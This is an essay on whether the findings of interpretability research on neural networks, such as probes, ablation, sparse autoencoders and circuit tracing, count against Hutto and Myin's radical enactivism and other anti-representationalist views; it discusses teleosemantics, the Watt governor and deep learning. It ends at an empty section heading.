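# Radical enactivism, anti-representationalism and the evidence from deep learning

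## Representation, content and what is measured inside a neural network

Cognitive scientists usually explain what a mind does with mental representations, which are states inside a person, an animal or a machine that stand for things outside it. On this account, a driver slows for a bend because a state of the driver's brain stands for the bend, and further processing works on that state. Radical enactivism rejects this account for much of what minds do. In *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), its founders, the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, model basic cognition on the activity of living things, whose responses to their surroundings can be complex and stretch over long periods. They argue that this activity requires no inner state that could be true or false of the surroundings. In their view, only some cognition involves claims about how things are, and that kind depends on social and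 cultural practices.

Researchers who examine the inside of artificial neural networks report finding what they call representations, which seems to contradict anti-representationalism. One group trained a network only on transcripts of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers later read the layout of the board from the network's internal activity, as Millière and Buckner (2026) recount in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found structure corresponding to space and time inside Llama-2, a family of language models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) presents this result alongside the Othello work.

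Whether the two groups contradict each other depends on what a state must do to count as a representation and on what the machine-learning researchers' instruments measure. These researchers often require less of a representation than philosophers do.

### Vehicles, contents and covariation

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of any representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state itself, which has causes and effects like any other state. The content is what the state represents about the world, and a state can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate, because it has content. A printed word's shape is its vehicle and its meaning is its content, so a change of typeface alters the vehicle but leaves the content the same.

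In *How to Think about Mental Content*, the philosopher Frances Egan illustrates the distinction between vehicles and contents with an adding machine. The machine enters one physical state, then a second, and these two cause it to enter a third. If an observer assigns a number to each type of state, and the number for the third state is always the sum of the other two, the observer can describe the machine as computing addition. The physical states are the vehicles and the numbers are the contents. The machine would go through the same states if nobody had assigned the numbers. Egan adds that such mappings are easy to find, which is why many philosophers want a further natural relation between a state and what it represents.

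Covariation is an obvious candidate. *The Hard Problem of Content* (Miłkowski, 2015) quotes Hutto and Myin's definition, on which one thing's state carries information about another's if the two states go together by law, or reliably enough. Smoke covaries with fire. The number of rings in a tree trunk covaries with the tree's age, so a forester who counts 75 rings can conclude that the tree lived for 75 years.

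Psyche's *Wilfrid Sellars, sensory experience and the ‘Myth of the Given’* (2021) considers whether an oak's rings amount to a claim that it is 75, using a case in which the covariation between rings and age fails. Two trees date from the same year, but one stopped growing for a year and so has one ring fewer. Anyone who judges its age by its rings will get it wrong. The mistake is made by the person counting, because the tree makes no claim about its age.

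Unlike tree rings, a birth certificate states a date of birth. If the clerk wrote 1984 for 1948, the certificate is false, even if it sits in a locked drawer and misleads nobody. A certificate also keeps its content when covariation is poor. If careless clerks made many errors, the certificates in a registry would match people's ages poorly, but each would still state a date of birth, whereas tree rings that stopped matching the ages of trees would carry no information about age.

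Miłkowski defends mental representation against Hutto and Myin, but he agrees with them that covariation does not amount to content. He argues that covariation is symmetric, while representation need not be. If the number of rings in a tree covaries with its age, then its age also covaries with the number of rings, but nobody takes a tree's age to represent its rings.

Another difficulty is what the philosopher Jerry Fodor named the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain it with a brain state that occurs when a person sees a dog. The state covaries with dogs, but also with the pattern of light that dogs reflect and with the image on the retina, and in poor light a horse may set it off. Covariation alone does not determine which of these the state represents. It also does not make the response to the horse an error, since one could equally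 say that the state covaries with dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light. Hutto and Myin use the term "hard problem of content" for the task of explaining how natural facts of this sort could give rise to states with accuracy conditions.

### How a network turns input into activations

An artificial neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers in it. The calculation proceeds in layers of simple units, which researchers call neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Every connection between units has a number attached, its weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight on that connection, adds up the results and puts the sum through a fixed function, for instance one that replaces negative sums with zero. If x is the list of numbers entering a layer, W the table of weights, b a list of adjustable constants and f the fixed function, then the layer's output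 is

h = f(Wx + b).

The list h is an activation vector. The next layer takes it as input and produces another vector, and so on to the output. A layer with 4,000 units therefore maps each input to a point in a 4,000-dimensional space. Much of what researchers report about the insides of networks concerns the geometry of such spaces, meaning which inputs are close together and along which directions they differ.

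Language models apply this scheme to text. They first break the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and give each token a starting vector. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention to update each token's vector with information from other tokens. Millière and Buckner use the example "The student chose the class because it was easy". The vector for "it" starts out the same in every sentence, but attention can add information from "class" as the vector passes through the layers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token that might come next.

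Training changes the weights. Before training they are more or less random and so are the predictions. In next-token prediction, the main stage of training for a language model, the model receives a stretch of text and computes

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each possible next token given the ones before it. After "To be or not to", a good model puts most of the probability on "be". A loss function scores the prediction, typically as −log P of the token that really came next, so that a confident right answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. An algorithm then nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over a body of text that can run to trillions of words. To produce text, the model picks a likely next token, appends it and predicts again. Developers of chatbots add a second stage, post-training, in which they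 train the model further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its answers.

After training, a network's weights normally stay fixed, while its activations are computed anew for each input. When researchers claim that a network represents something about an input sentence, the vehicle they propose is usually a pattern of activations, and the weights make that pattern appear for the right inputs.

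Nobody writes the layout of an Othello board or the rules of English grammar into a neural network's weights. Developers choose how a model learns, but they have to discover what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Their survey covers mechanistic interpretability, the research that tries to discover this. In an early success, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus worked out in 2014 what the units in an image-recognition network respond to. Units in the early layers responded to edges and units in deeper layers to more complex patterns, although no one had programmed the network to detect either.

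### Four tools for looking inside

Interpretability researchers call a property that a network picks up in this way a feature. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that the word sometimes refers to a part of the network, such as a neuron (a vehicle), and sometimes to a thing in the world, such as the Golden Gate Bridge (a content). Here "feature" means the property. Its vehicle is often a direction in activation space, and the further a vector lies along that direction, the more strongly the network registers the property. Single neurons make poor vehicles because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis, superposition, is that networks fit in more features than they have neurons by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another.

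An example from grammar shows how the tools differ. After "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Does the model register that the subject is plural?

A linear probe tests whether a property can be read from a layer's activations by a simple rule. The researcher collects sentences whose subjects are known to be singular or plural, runs them through the model and records the activation vector h for each. A separate small classifier then learns a direction w and a constant b such that w·h + b is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. If the classifier also correctly sorts sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about number. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares probes to thermometers, which is apt because a probe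 takes a reading without changing the model. For the same reason, a successful probe shows only that the activations covary with the property, and the model may not use that information.

Interventions test whether a model uses the information in its activations. The researcher changes the activations partway through the calculation and checks whether the output changes as expected. Ablation removes information. In 2022, Karim Lasri and colleagues erased the information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and its subject–verb agreement got worse. Millière and Buckner count this as strong evidence that the model had been relying on that information. Patching copies activations from one run into another. For example, a researcher might copy activations from "The keys to the cabinet" into a run on "The key to the cabinet" and see whether "are" becomes more likely. Steering adds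 a chosen direction to the activations to push the model's behaviour one way, for example towards flattery or away from it.

Probes and most interventions require the researcher to guess the feature in advance. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to find out which features a layer encodes when they have no list to start from. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation vector h as a sum a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where the d's are directions from a large learned dictionary and nearly all of the a's are zero for any given input. Its training loss is commonly ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣ|aᵢ|. The first term penalizes a bad reconstruction ĥ, and the second penalizes the use of too many directions at once. The researcher then labels each direction by looking at which inputs activate it. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, the method worked on models with billions of parameters.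 A known weakness is feature splitting, in which different settings of the autoencoder yield coarser or finer features from the same layer. Williams and colleagues note that researchers have no principled way to choose between the results, and doubt that a single correct list exists.

Researchers use circuit tracing to find the steps by which a particular input led to a particular output. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes the basic idea, which is to treat the network as a graph whose nodes are components or features and whose arrows are the flow of activation between them, then look for the part of the graph that produces the output. In early studies, researchers did this by patching components by hand. In recent work on large models, they replace parts of the network with a more readable substitute built from sparse features, run one prompt through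 it, and draw a graph of how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. Since the graph describes the substitute, they then intervene on the original model to check that it behaves as the graph predicts.

### Three readings of the same result

Suppose all four tools agree about the keys and the cabinet. A probe decodes "plural" from a direction in the activations, erasing that direction breaks verb agreement, a sparse autoencoder finds the same direction without being told to look for it, and a traced circuit runs from it to the verb. Millière and Buckner, who think language models do represent grammar, caution that decodable information with a causal role is not enough for representation. A representational state must also be able to be wrong, and saying when it is wrong requires a theory of what the state is supposed to do.

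Anti-representationalists, who hold that much or all of cognition works without content, can accept every measurement and describe the direction as structure that covaries with the subject's number and drives the choice of verb. Representationalists hold that the state represents the subject as plural, and misrepresents it when it is singular, given the right further facts, such as a training history that selected the state for carrying this information. Deflationists agree that the state and its effects are real but treat its content as a useful description supplied by the theorist. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan calls such a description a gloss and holds that the same state could have had a different content or none.

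The three camps disagree about whether findings of this kind show content inside a network or only structure that causes its behaviour. A more accurate probe would not settle the disagreement, because all three expect the same result from it.

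## Radical enactivism: why Hutto and Myin say basic minds have no content

Hutto and Myin accept that some thinking has content, and they describe themselves as "not content deniers". In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), which introduced their view, they attack the assumption that even basic cognition must have content.

Hutto and Myin use "basic cognition" to mean all cognition that does not involve public language or other shared symbols, as the philosopher Evan Thompson explains in his 2018 review of *Evolving Enactivism*. It includes whatever cognition bacteria, plants and non-human animals have, and much of adult human cognition, such as finding a way through unfamiliar terrain or following another person's gaze.

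Hutto and Myin have two reasons for denying that basic minds have content. The first is that nobody has explained, in terms a scientist could accept, how such minds could come to have it. The second is that we can explain what basic minds do just as well without it.

Hutto and Myin support the second reason partly with evidence from robotics. Matthen's *Critical Notice of Hutto and Myin Radicalizing Enactivism* describes a robot, built by Rodney Brooks in the late 1980s, that wandered about without hitting things. Its sonar took new readings every second. One part of the control system halted the robot if something lay directly ahead. Another treated each obstacle as if it pushed the robot away, with a force that weakened with the square of the distance. Earlier designs relied on an internal map of the surroundings, but Brooks found that he could do without one. Hutto and Myin take such robots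 to show that a system can act intelligently by continuously interacting with its surroundings, without stored knowledge of them.

### The hard problem of content, step by step

Hutto and Myin's first reason is the hard problem of content. They raise it against philosophical naturalists, who want to explain content using only facts that the sciences already recognise.

1. A state has content only if it has accuracy conditions.
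2. Covariation is everywhere in nature and supplies no accuracy conditions. Likeness of structure is also common and does not supply them either.
3. Biological function adds a standard of success and failure. It explains what a creature's response is for, and so what the creature targets.
4. Function does not settle how the creature represents its target, and a failure to perform a function is not yet a falsehood.
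5. Covariation, likeness and function therefore do not yield content, even in combination.

The argument is about what existing theories can explain, so it does not by itself show that basic minds have no content. Rolla (2022), in *Do babies represent?*, defends Hutto and Myin by filling this gap with a dilemma. Representationalists must either concede that some cognition lacks content or give the explanation they have promised but not yet delivered. Rolla thinks that this is all Hutto and Myin need. But an explanation that nobody has yet given may still be possible, so the argument challenges representationalists without refuting them. The case therefore depends heavily on the second reason, that content adds nothing to explanations of basic cognition.

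Matthen, who like Miłkowski defends representation, also accepts that covariation alone is not content. The two part from Hutto and Myin over function.

### The frog and the fly

Hutto and Myin regard teleosemantics as the most promising naturalistic theory of content. Teleosemantic theories derive a state's content from what selection or training shaped the state to do. In his review of *Radicalizing Enactivism*, Tom Roberts (2013) distinguishes two ingredients in these theories: a signal that covaries with something in the world, and a consumer, which is another part of the organism that uses the signal to do a job.

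Philosophers usually illustrate the theory with a frog. Cells in the frog's visual system respond to small, dark, moving things, and the system that controls the tongue uses this response to aim a snap. Frogs that snapped this way ate more and left more offspring. A teleosemanticist can say that the cells' activity represents food, because the tongue system does its job only when food is there. If the cells respond when there is no food, they misrepresent. The theory thus seems to allow for error, which covariation could not.

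Suppose someone flicks a lead pellet past the frog and the frog snaps at it. If the content of the frog's state is "food here" or "fly here", the state is false. If the content is "small dark moving thing here", the state is true, even though the frog gets no food. The frog's evolutionary history does not determine which content the state has, because in the ponds where frogs evolved the small dark moving things were mostly flies, and flies were food. Hutto and Myin borrow this point from Jerry Fodor, whom Thompson quotes as saying that Darwin cares "how many flies you eat, but not what description you eat them under".

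In 1995 Goode and Griffiths argued that nobody has to choose between these descriptions because they complement one another, so the frog's state could represent something small, dark and moving, something nutritious, and a fly, all at once. Hutto and Myin answer that even a principled way of assigning content would not give content a causal role. If content depends on evolutionary history, it can help to explain why frogs have these cells. But it plays no part in how the cells move the tongue, since a frog with the same body and no such history would snap in the same way.

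They also hold that biological norms are the wrong kind to explain content. A heart that stops pumping has failed to do what hearts are for, but it has not misrepresented anything. They think the frog that snaps at a pellet fails in a similar way.

### Directed at the world without describing it

Hutto and Myin keep the evolutionary part of teleosemantics and drop its account of content. They call what remains teleosemiotics, and it explains how a creature's responses come to have targets. They call this directedness Ur-intentionality (the German prefix "ur-" means original or primitive). The frog targets flies because its ancestors survived by catching them. It can hit or miss a fly, but no state of the frog represents the fly as being any particular way.

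Matthen compares this with wrestling. Anyone who wrestles with the tallest man in Regina, Saskatchewan, is wrestling with him under every description he satisfies, whether or not they know his height. In the same way, a frog that targets a fly targets something that is also a dark speck and food, so there is no description to choose. Matthen then asks what separates cognition from wrestling, or from the sun warming someone's hair. Hutto and Myin can point to the history that gave the frog's response its target. But the pellet is a problem for this answer too. The frog's snap at the pellet missed if its target is food, but hit if its target is small dark moving things. Ur-intentionality avoids the question of how the frog describes the fly, but Hutto and Myin still need the frog's history to determine what kind of thing it targets.

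The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa has asked what a brain does if it does not process information or transform representations. Hutto and Myin reply that a brain is sensitive to information, meaning that its activity comes to depend on how things are in the world and influences what the animal does. They reject the idea that information is a commodity the brain picks up, stores and passes along. Following the philosopher of physics Christopher Timpson, they point out that "information" is an abstract noun and that sending information is not like transporting potatoes or butter.

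Hutto and Myin also borrow from Rosa Cao, who looked for signals with content inside the brain and found very few. On her analysis, a message between two neurons could mean hardly more than "I'm active!", because a neuron responds only to local chemistry, even when its activity correlates well with something in the outside world. Cao still allows that areas of the brain may carry some minimal content. Hutto and Myin reject this and extend her conclusion about single neurons to all neural activity.

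Hutto and Myin call the resulting view a duplex account of the mind. Adult humans have both contentless cognition and cognition with content, and the second kind arises when children master shared practices of making claims. The two kinds interact. For instance, a person remembering a holiday may re-enact a scene in a contentless way and also tell a story about it that could be false.

### Can function or organisation supply content?

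Miłkowski thinks philosophers solved the hard problem decades ago, and he cites Fred Dretske's 1986 account as an example. Suppose a state d in an animal has the function of indicating the condition of some thing w, and does so partly by being G when w is F. Then d's being G means that w is F, even when d malfunctions and w is not F. In a visual hallucination, neurons that have the function of indicating what is in view are active although nothing in view corresponds to their activity, so their content stays the same but is false.

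This succeeds only if "indicating that w is F" already has the form of a claim. Miłkowski thinks it does, since it ascribes a property to a thing. For Hutto and Myin, indication is only covariation, and a state that fails to covary with what it is supposed to has malfunctioned, as a heart can. Dretske's formula also doesn't settle the frog case, because it does not say which property the cells have the function of indicating. Miłkowski makes a better point about the burden of proof. Scientists use measurements without first explaining what measurement is, and they may use content to explain behaviour without first explaining what content is. If so, the hard problem gives them no reason to stop using it, and Hutto and Myin must show that content adds nothing to the explanations.

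Matthen argues that beliefs have content because they belong to a system whose states affect one another in ways that respect the logic of the information they carry. If Sally believes that p, and that if p then q, she will tend to believe that q. Covariation between each of her beliefs and the facts would not guarantee this. Matthen finds the same organisation in vision. Some cells respond to circles, lines or ovals, and an area that recognises faces becomes active only when these shapes are arranged as a face. When sight and touch give conflicting information about an object's shape, the brain gives more weight to whichever is more reliable at the time.

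Matthen has found a gap in the argument. Hutto and Myin infer that if covariation is not content, content must involve some richer kind of information, but organisation might be what is missing. It is less clear that organisation is enough, because the states of Egan's adding machine also follow one another in a way that mirrors arithmetic, but an observer assigned the numbers to them. Matthen adds biological function to fix what the states carry information about, which brings back the dispute over the frog.

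### One standard for minds and another for language

Hutto and Myin accept that sentences can be true or false, but Miłkowski objects that nobody has a complete theory of truth for any natural language. People can state the truth conditions of simple sentences, and vision scientists can likewise state when simple perceptual states are accurate. He argues that if Hutto and Myin demand a full naturalistic account before they grant content to perception, they should demand one for language too. They would then have to accept content in both or in neither, and accepting it in neither would mean that nothing is true, including their own theory.

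Hutto and Myin reply that the hard problem is insoluble only for theorists who restrict themselves to covariation, likeness and function. They draw on anthropology, developmental psychology and other sciences of social life, and people who speak a language hold one another to standards of correctness that frogs do not have. This relevant difference between speakers and frogs answers the charge of inconsistency, but it does not explain how the standards arise. Roberts notes that Hutto and Myin demand much of other theories while saying little about their own account of content. Thompson, who is sympathetic to their attack on representationalism, finds "not so much a positive account as a proposal for an account".

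### Perception and error

Several critics think that Hutto and Myin leave animals with too little experience of the world. One is Noë, who developed an earlier form of enactivism in which an animal perceives by using its practical knowledge of how movement changes what it senses. In *The enactive approach*, Noë (2021) accuses Hutto and Myin of reductionism, saying that they treat an organism as a robot that evolution has set up to be triggered by stimuli. He also finds a faulty inference in their book. They argue that an animal's brain contains no representations and conclude that its experience has no content. This follows only if the content of an experience would have to be inside the head, an assumption that enactivists in particular should reject.

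Noë's objection has some force, because Hutto and Myin move between claims about brains and claims about whole animals. But they can also argue that if biology supplies no norms of truth, it supplies none for whole animals either. They also deny that an animal without representations must be a mere stimulus–response mechanism, since living things can adapt flexibly to their circumstances. Noë's objection doesn't support the claim that there is content inside a neural network, since he too rejects inner representations.

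Thompson objects to how Hutto and Myin use the word "content". Philosophers in the tradition of Merleau-Ponty hold that basic experience has non-representational content, because things always appear to an animal in some way, such as edible or threatening. Hutto and Myin reserve the word for states with accuracy conditions. Part of this disagreement is verbal, since Thompson does not believe that brains contain representations either. His substantive complaint is that Hutto and Myin agree that things look and feel certain ways to animals, but do not explain how this can be so if no state presents things as being any way.

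Misperception is harder for Hutto and Myin to explain. In *Prospects of enactivist approaches to intentionality and cognition*, Schlicht and Starzak (2019) take up James Gibson's idea that animals directly perceive affordances, the opportunities for action in their surroundings. A rotten log may look fit to sit on, and a baseball glued to a table may look throwable. They infer from such cases that perceptions of affordances have accuracy conditions. Hutto and Myin could reply that only the action fails, when the log gives way. But a walker who passes the log without sitting down still seems to have seen it wrongly, even though no action failed. Roberts similarly argues that if perception never attributes properties to things, it becomes hard to distinguish illusion from accurate perception, even in human adults.

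Schlicht and Starzak also pose a dilemma about the claim that perception is direct. If the claim describes only how perceiving feels, a representationalist can accept it. If it means that the brain does no prior processing, neuroscience contradicts it, because some patients lose only colour vision or only motion vision, which suggests that the brain handles these features separately before combining them. This evidence would refute anyone who denied that perception involves processing, but Hutto and Myin deny only that the processing has content, and evidence that it happens in stages does not settle whether it does.

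Infants are an important test for Hutto and Myin because infants perceive and act before they have language. In an experiment that Baillargeon and DeVos published in 1991, infants of three and a half months watched a toy carrot slide behind a screen with a window in its upper half. A short carrot could pass below the window unseen, but a tall one should have shown in it. When the tall carrot passed without appearing, the infants looked longer, as if surprised. Many psychologists conclude that the infants represented the hidden carrot. Rolla replies that an anticipation can go unfulfilled without having been a true or false prediction, as when a walker expects another stair and their foot comes down hard. The infants' behaviour fits both interpretations. But Rolla concedes that Hutto and Myin's account of where content comes from would fail if psychologists showed that infants represent things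 before they can speak.

### Learning without stored content

Matthen thinks Brooks's robots are a poor guide to animals because they did not learn. The sea hare, a marine slug with about 20,000 neurons, learns to withdraw its gill in response to a new signal. The change outlasts the training, so it cannot consist in the interaction itself. Matthen calls it a stored representation of a regularity in the animal's surroundings.

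The neuroscientist Eric Thomson put a similar case to Hutto and Myin in a discussion on the Brains blog. A young songbird hears an adult sing, may then stay silent for months, and sings badly at first. It gradually brings its song closer to the adult's by listening to itself, and a deafened bird never succeeds. Before the bird can sing well, some of its neurons respond to the adult's song. Thomson concludes that the bird has stored a template of the adult's song and corrects its own singing to match.

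Myin accepts these facts but rejects the description. Hearing the adult changed the structure of the young bird's brain, and the changed structure affects how it later learns to sing. He borrows the phrase "specificity without specification" to say that the change is specific to one song without specifying what the song is. He argues that talk of storing and retrieving information adds nothing to an account of changed connections between neurons. Thomson answers that covariation already is information, and that an inner state which covaries with the song and has the function of guiding behaviour is a representation. Both can describe the whole process, so the facts about the bird do not decide between them. Thomson's description does have a practical advantage. It makes clear why the bird needs to hear itself, since it must compare its own song with something.

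### What follows for a trained network

Hutto and Myin do not appear to have published anything on deep learning or language models between 2023 and 2026. Hutto has also described enactivism as a philosophical framework rather than a single well-defined empirical theory, so we should not expect it to make exact predictions. But Myin's account of the songbird applies to a network with little change. Training changes the weights much as hearing the adult changed the bird's brain. Myin could accept that a model's activations track whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and drive its choice of verb form, without granting that they have content. To refute this reading, a critic would need a case in which content explains something about the network's behaviour that covariation, structure and causes do not.

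One of Hutto and Myin's arguments about brains does not apply to artificial networks. They suspect that computation belongs to scientists' models of the brain and not to the brain itself. An artificial network certainly computes, and the same calculation can run on different kinds of chip. But computing alone does not give a network content, since an adding machine computes too.

It is also unclear whether a network could have Ur-intentionality. Hutto and Myin model basic cognition on living things, and a network has no body to keep alive. But their evolutionary explanation of what brains respond to includes individual development and learning, and training might count as learning in this sense. If it does, a network could have targets, though it would still be unclear whether a language model's target is the next word or the things the words are about. If training does not count, the network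 has neither content nor directedness, however well its activations track the world.

Language models fit the duplex account badly. Hutto and Myin think content arises when creatures that already cope with the world learn to use public symbols, but a language model learns the symbols without first coping with the world. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* poses a related dilemma for enactivists who tie language to sense-making, the meaningful perspective of a living being. Either language models can make sense of things without a living body, or their skill with language does not require sense-making.

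## Other anti-representationalists and their readings of deep learning

Hutto and Myin argue that nobody can explain where the content of basic minds would come from. Other anti-representationalists leave that question aside. They look at how particular systems work and argue that we can explain what these systems do without positing inner states that stand for things. The best known are the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the philosophers Tim van Gelder and Anthony Chemero.

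### Robots without a central model

Engineers in the 1980s usually divided a robot's control system into perception, planning and action. Perception built a description of the surroundings, and planning used it. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) divided the system by activity instead. Each part, such as the one that avoided obstacles, had its own route from the sensors to the motors. The parts had little to pass to one another, so they needed no shared description, and the robot could sense its surroundings again instead of consulting a model of them.

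Brooks later complained that critics took him to forbid all representation. *Intelligence without Representation*, a history of his work with the same title as his own paper, quotes his correction. He had rejected traditional AI's representation schemes and explicit representations of goals, but he allowed partial models of the world. His robots are therefore good evidence that a machine can get around an office without a detailed central model, but weaker evidence that it can do so without any content. A sonar reading that steers the robot away from a wall covaries with the wall's distance and guides behaviour, and some representationalists require little more than this for content.

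Brooks's reason for dropping the shared description does not apply to a language model, because its layers cannot get fresh input from the world. Each layer works on vectors that earlier layers produced. In this respect a language model is closer to the designs Brooks rejected, although no engineer decided what its vectors should describe.

### The Watt governor

Van Gelder (1995), in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?*, used the example of a steam engine, whose flywheel should turn at a constant speed even when the steam pressure and the load vary. A control device could achieve this by repeatedly measuring the speed, comparing it with the desired speed, calculating a correction and then adjusting the throttle valve. Such a device would need an inner state that stood for the measured speed.

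The governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in the late eighteenth century does the job differently. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle, which carries two hinged arms with a metal ball at the end of each. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage connects the arms to the throttle valve, so rising arms let less steam through and the engine slows. When it runs too slowly, the arms sink and the valve opens. If θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical and ω is the engine's speed, the arms obey

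θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′,

where θ′ is the rate at which the angle changes, θ″ is its acceleration, n is the gear ratio, l is the length of the arms, g is gravity and r is the friction at the hinges. The first term is the outward swing, the second is the pull of gravity and the third is friction. Another equation describes how the engine's speed changes with the throttle, and so with θ. At every moment the speed affects how the angle is changing, and the angle affects how the speed is changing. Van Gelder calls this relation coupling, and he suggests that minds may work more like the governor than like the step-by-step procedure.

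The philosopher William Bechtel replied that the angle of the arms does stand in for the engine's speed. At a steady speed the arms hang still, so θ′ and θ″ are zero and the equation reduces to

cos θ = g/(l n²ω²).

Each angle then corresponds to one speed. Arms half a metre long hang at about 44 degrees when the spindle turns 50 times a minute, and at about 69 degrees when it turns 70 times. The valve responds to the angle, and the device works because the angle corresponds to the speed.

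Van Gelder had anticipated this reply and answered that correlation is not representation, and that the correlation holds only at steady speeds, since the arms lag behind when the speed changes. The lag is a weak objection, because a slow speedometer still indicates speed, and a representationalist can call its lag an error. Chemero has a better answer in *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science* (2009). He grants that one can describe the arms' angle as a representation, but argues that the description adds nothing because the equations already account for everything the governor does. The description does help an engineer, who can see from it that an electronic speed sensor could replace the arms. Chemero could respond that this explains the engineer's choices but not the governor's motion.

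The governor would also pass the usual tests of interpretability research. The formula for steady speeds works as a probe, because it recovers the engine's speed from the angle of the arms. Lifting the arms by hand is an intervention, and it slows the engine as expected. A researcher who can decode a feature from a network and change the output by altering it therefore has the same kind of evidence about the feature as we have about the arms. If this evidence alone is enough to count the feature as a representation, the arms should count too, and anyone who denies that the arms represent speed can say the same of the feature.

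### Is a neural network like a governor?

A single forward pass, in which a network turns one input into one output, has more in common with the procedure that van Gelder contrasted with the governor than with the governor itself. The input stays the same throughout, later layers have no effect on earlier ones, and the pass ends after a fixed number of steps.

When a language model writes, however, each token it produces becomes part of its next input. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, regard this external loop as essential to how such models work, because they think a model has no internal state or memory of its own. They compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes to himself. But a model can also use attention to draw on activations it computed at earlier tokens, which may carry information that the words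 do not show. These activations are not an independent memory, because the model could recompute them from the text. The loop runs mostly through the model's own writing. The model interacts with something else only when a person replies or a software tool returns a result, and this happens in turns, whereas the governor and the engine affect each other continuously.

Recurrent networks come closer. Their state at each step depends on their previous state as well as on the current input:

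hₜ = f(Whₜ₋₁ + Uxₜ + b),

where U is a second table of weights. Suppose an engineer trained a small recurrent network to control the throttle of a steam engine. Its output would change the engine's speed, and the speed would change its next input, so network and engine would be coupled much as van Gelder describes, only in small steps. A probe could probably read the engine's speed from the network's state, and philosophers could then repeat the argument about the arms.

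Chemero's argument is harder to apply to large networks than to the governor. Researchers with access to a model have its complete equations and can calculate its output from them. But the governor's equations are short enough for a person to see why it behaves as it does, while those of a large language model contain billions of weights. Researchers look for features because they need a shorter description, so there is clearly something for a further description to add to the equations. An anti-representationalist can still insist that this description need not mention content.

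### Habits instead of symbols

Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023), in *An Alternative to Cognitivism*, give perhaps the most detailed account of deep learning without inner representations. They mainly oppose cognitivism, the view that a mind manipulates inner symbols much as a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, manipulates the marks on its tape. A programmer decides what those marks stand for, but Beckmann and colleagues think many deep-learning researchers assume, without good evidence, that networks learn such symbols for themselves.

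Engineers might object that they use a network's representations every day. For example, they can run a photograph through a trained network, copy the activations from one of its last layers, and give this vector, called an embedding, to another system that sorts photographs. Beckmann and colleagues reply that the embedding is a representation for the engineer, who selects and uses it. They add that it belongs to one photograph rather than to a general property, and that nobody can recover the photograph from it alone, because infinitely many inputs could produce the same vector.

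This is a good argument against symbols that match things one to one, but it does not rule out features as representations. A direction that encodes "plural" corresponds to a general property, since it is the same direction for many different sentences. The network's later layers can also use it without an engineer. A representation does not have to allow anyone to recover the original, as a street map leaves out most of a city.

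Beckmann and colleagues describe deep learning in terms taken from phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, rather than in terms of symbols. Maurice Merleau-Ponty described a blind man so used to his cane that he feels things at its tip and no longer works out their shape from the pressure on his hand. On this view, past experiences settle into habits, like sediment in a liquid, rather than remaining as separate records. Beckmann and colleagues describe training in the same way. Examples adjust the weights, and the network gradually gains a better "grip" on its data.

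They compare an experiment by the psychologist Max Wertheimer with a network called RotNet. Wertheimer's subject watched a room through a mirror that tilted it by 45 degrees, and after a few minutes the room suddenly looked upright. Merleau-Ponty thought that objects in the room, especially faces, prompted the shift. RotNet's developers trained it to tell whether an image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and maps of its activity show that it too relies on faces. But a representationalist can accept the parallel and add that both the person and the network represent which way up the faces are.

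Beckmann and colleagues also explain imagination without stored symbols. On their account, someone who imagines a red thing reactivates part of the habit of seeing red. They call this reactivation "re-presentation", with a hyphen, and compare it with DeepDream, a technique that alters an image until it strongly activates a recognition network's output for some label.

Beckmann and colleagues concede that networks lack a living body, the temporal flow of human perception and the shared world in which people learn language. They also accept that researchers have found units closely tied to particular concepts, but reply that these units may have other roles too, and interpretability researchers agree. Another difficulty is that phenomenology suspends judgement about the external world, so it cannot settle whether a pattern of activations represents anything in that world. Although the preprint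 had the bolder title *Rejecting Cognitivism*, Beckmann and colleagues allow engineers to choose between their framework and the representationalist one, depending on the process they are studying.

Their case also relies on the claim that nobody can break a network's operations down into meaningful steps, but Beckmann's own later work counts against this. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use interpretability findings to argue that models have forms of understanding. They say that models form something like concepts, keep track of facts such as the position on an Othello board, and sometimes discover general principles. One of their examples is a small network that learned to add numbers modulo 113, where totals wrap round as hours do on a clock. Researchers found that it treats each number as an angle and combines the angles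 with trigonometric formulas.

The two papers are compatible about symbols. Beckmann and Queloz describe features as overlapping directions spread across many neurons, unlike marks on a tape. They also stress that models often combine several rough methods. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines an estimate that the total is around 92 with separate calculations of the last digit. But in 2023 Beckmann and colleagues denied that a network operates on internal representations of its own, whereas Beckmann and Queloz hold that internal representations of the Othello board cause a network's moves. One could reconcile these claims by taking the later paper to mean representation in the thin sense, since it gives no theory of accuracy conditions. Beckmann and Queloz do not propose this reading or cite the earlier paper.

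### A library that talks

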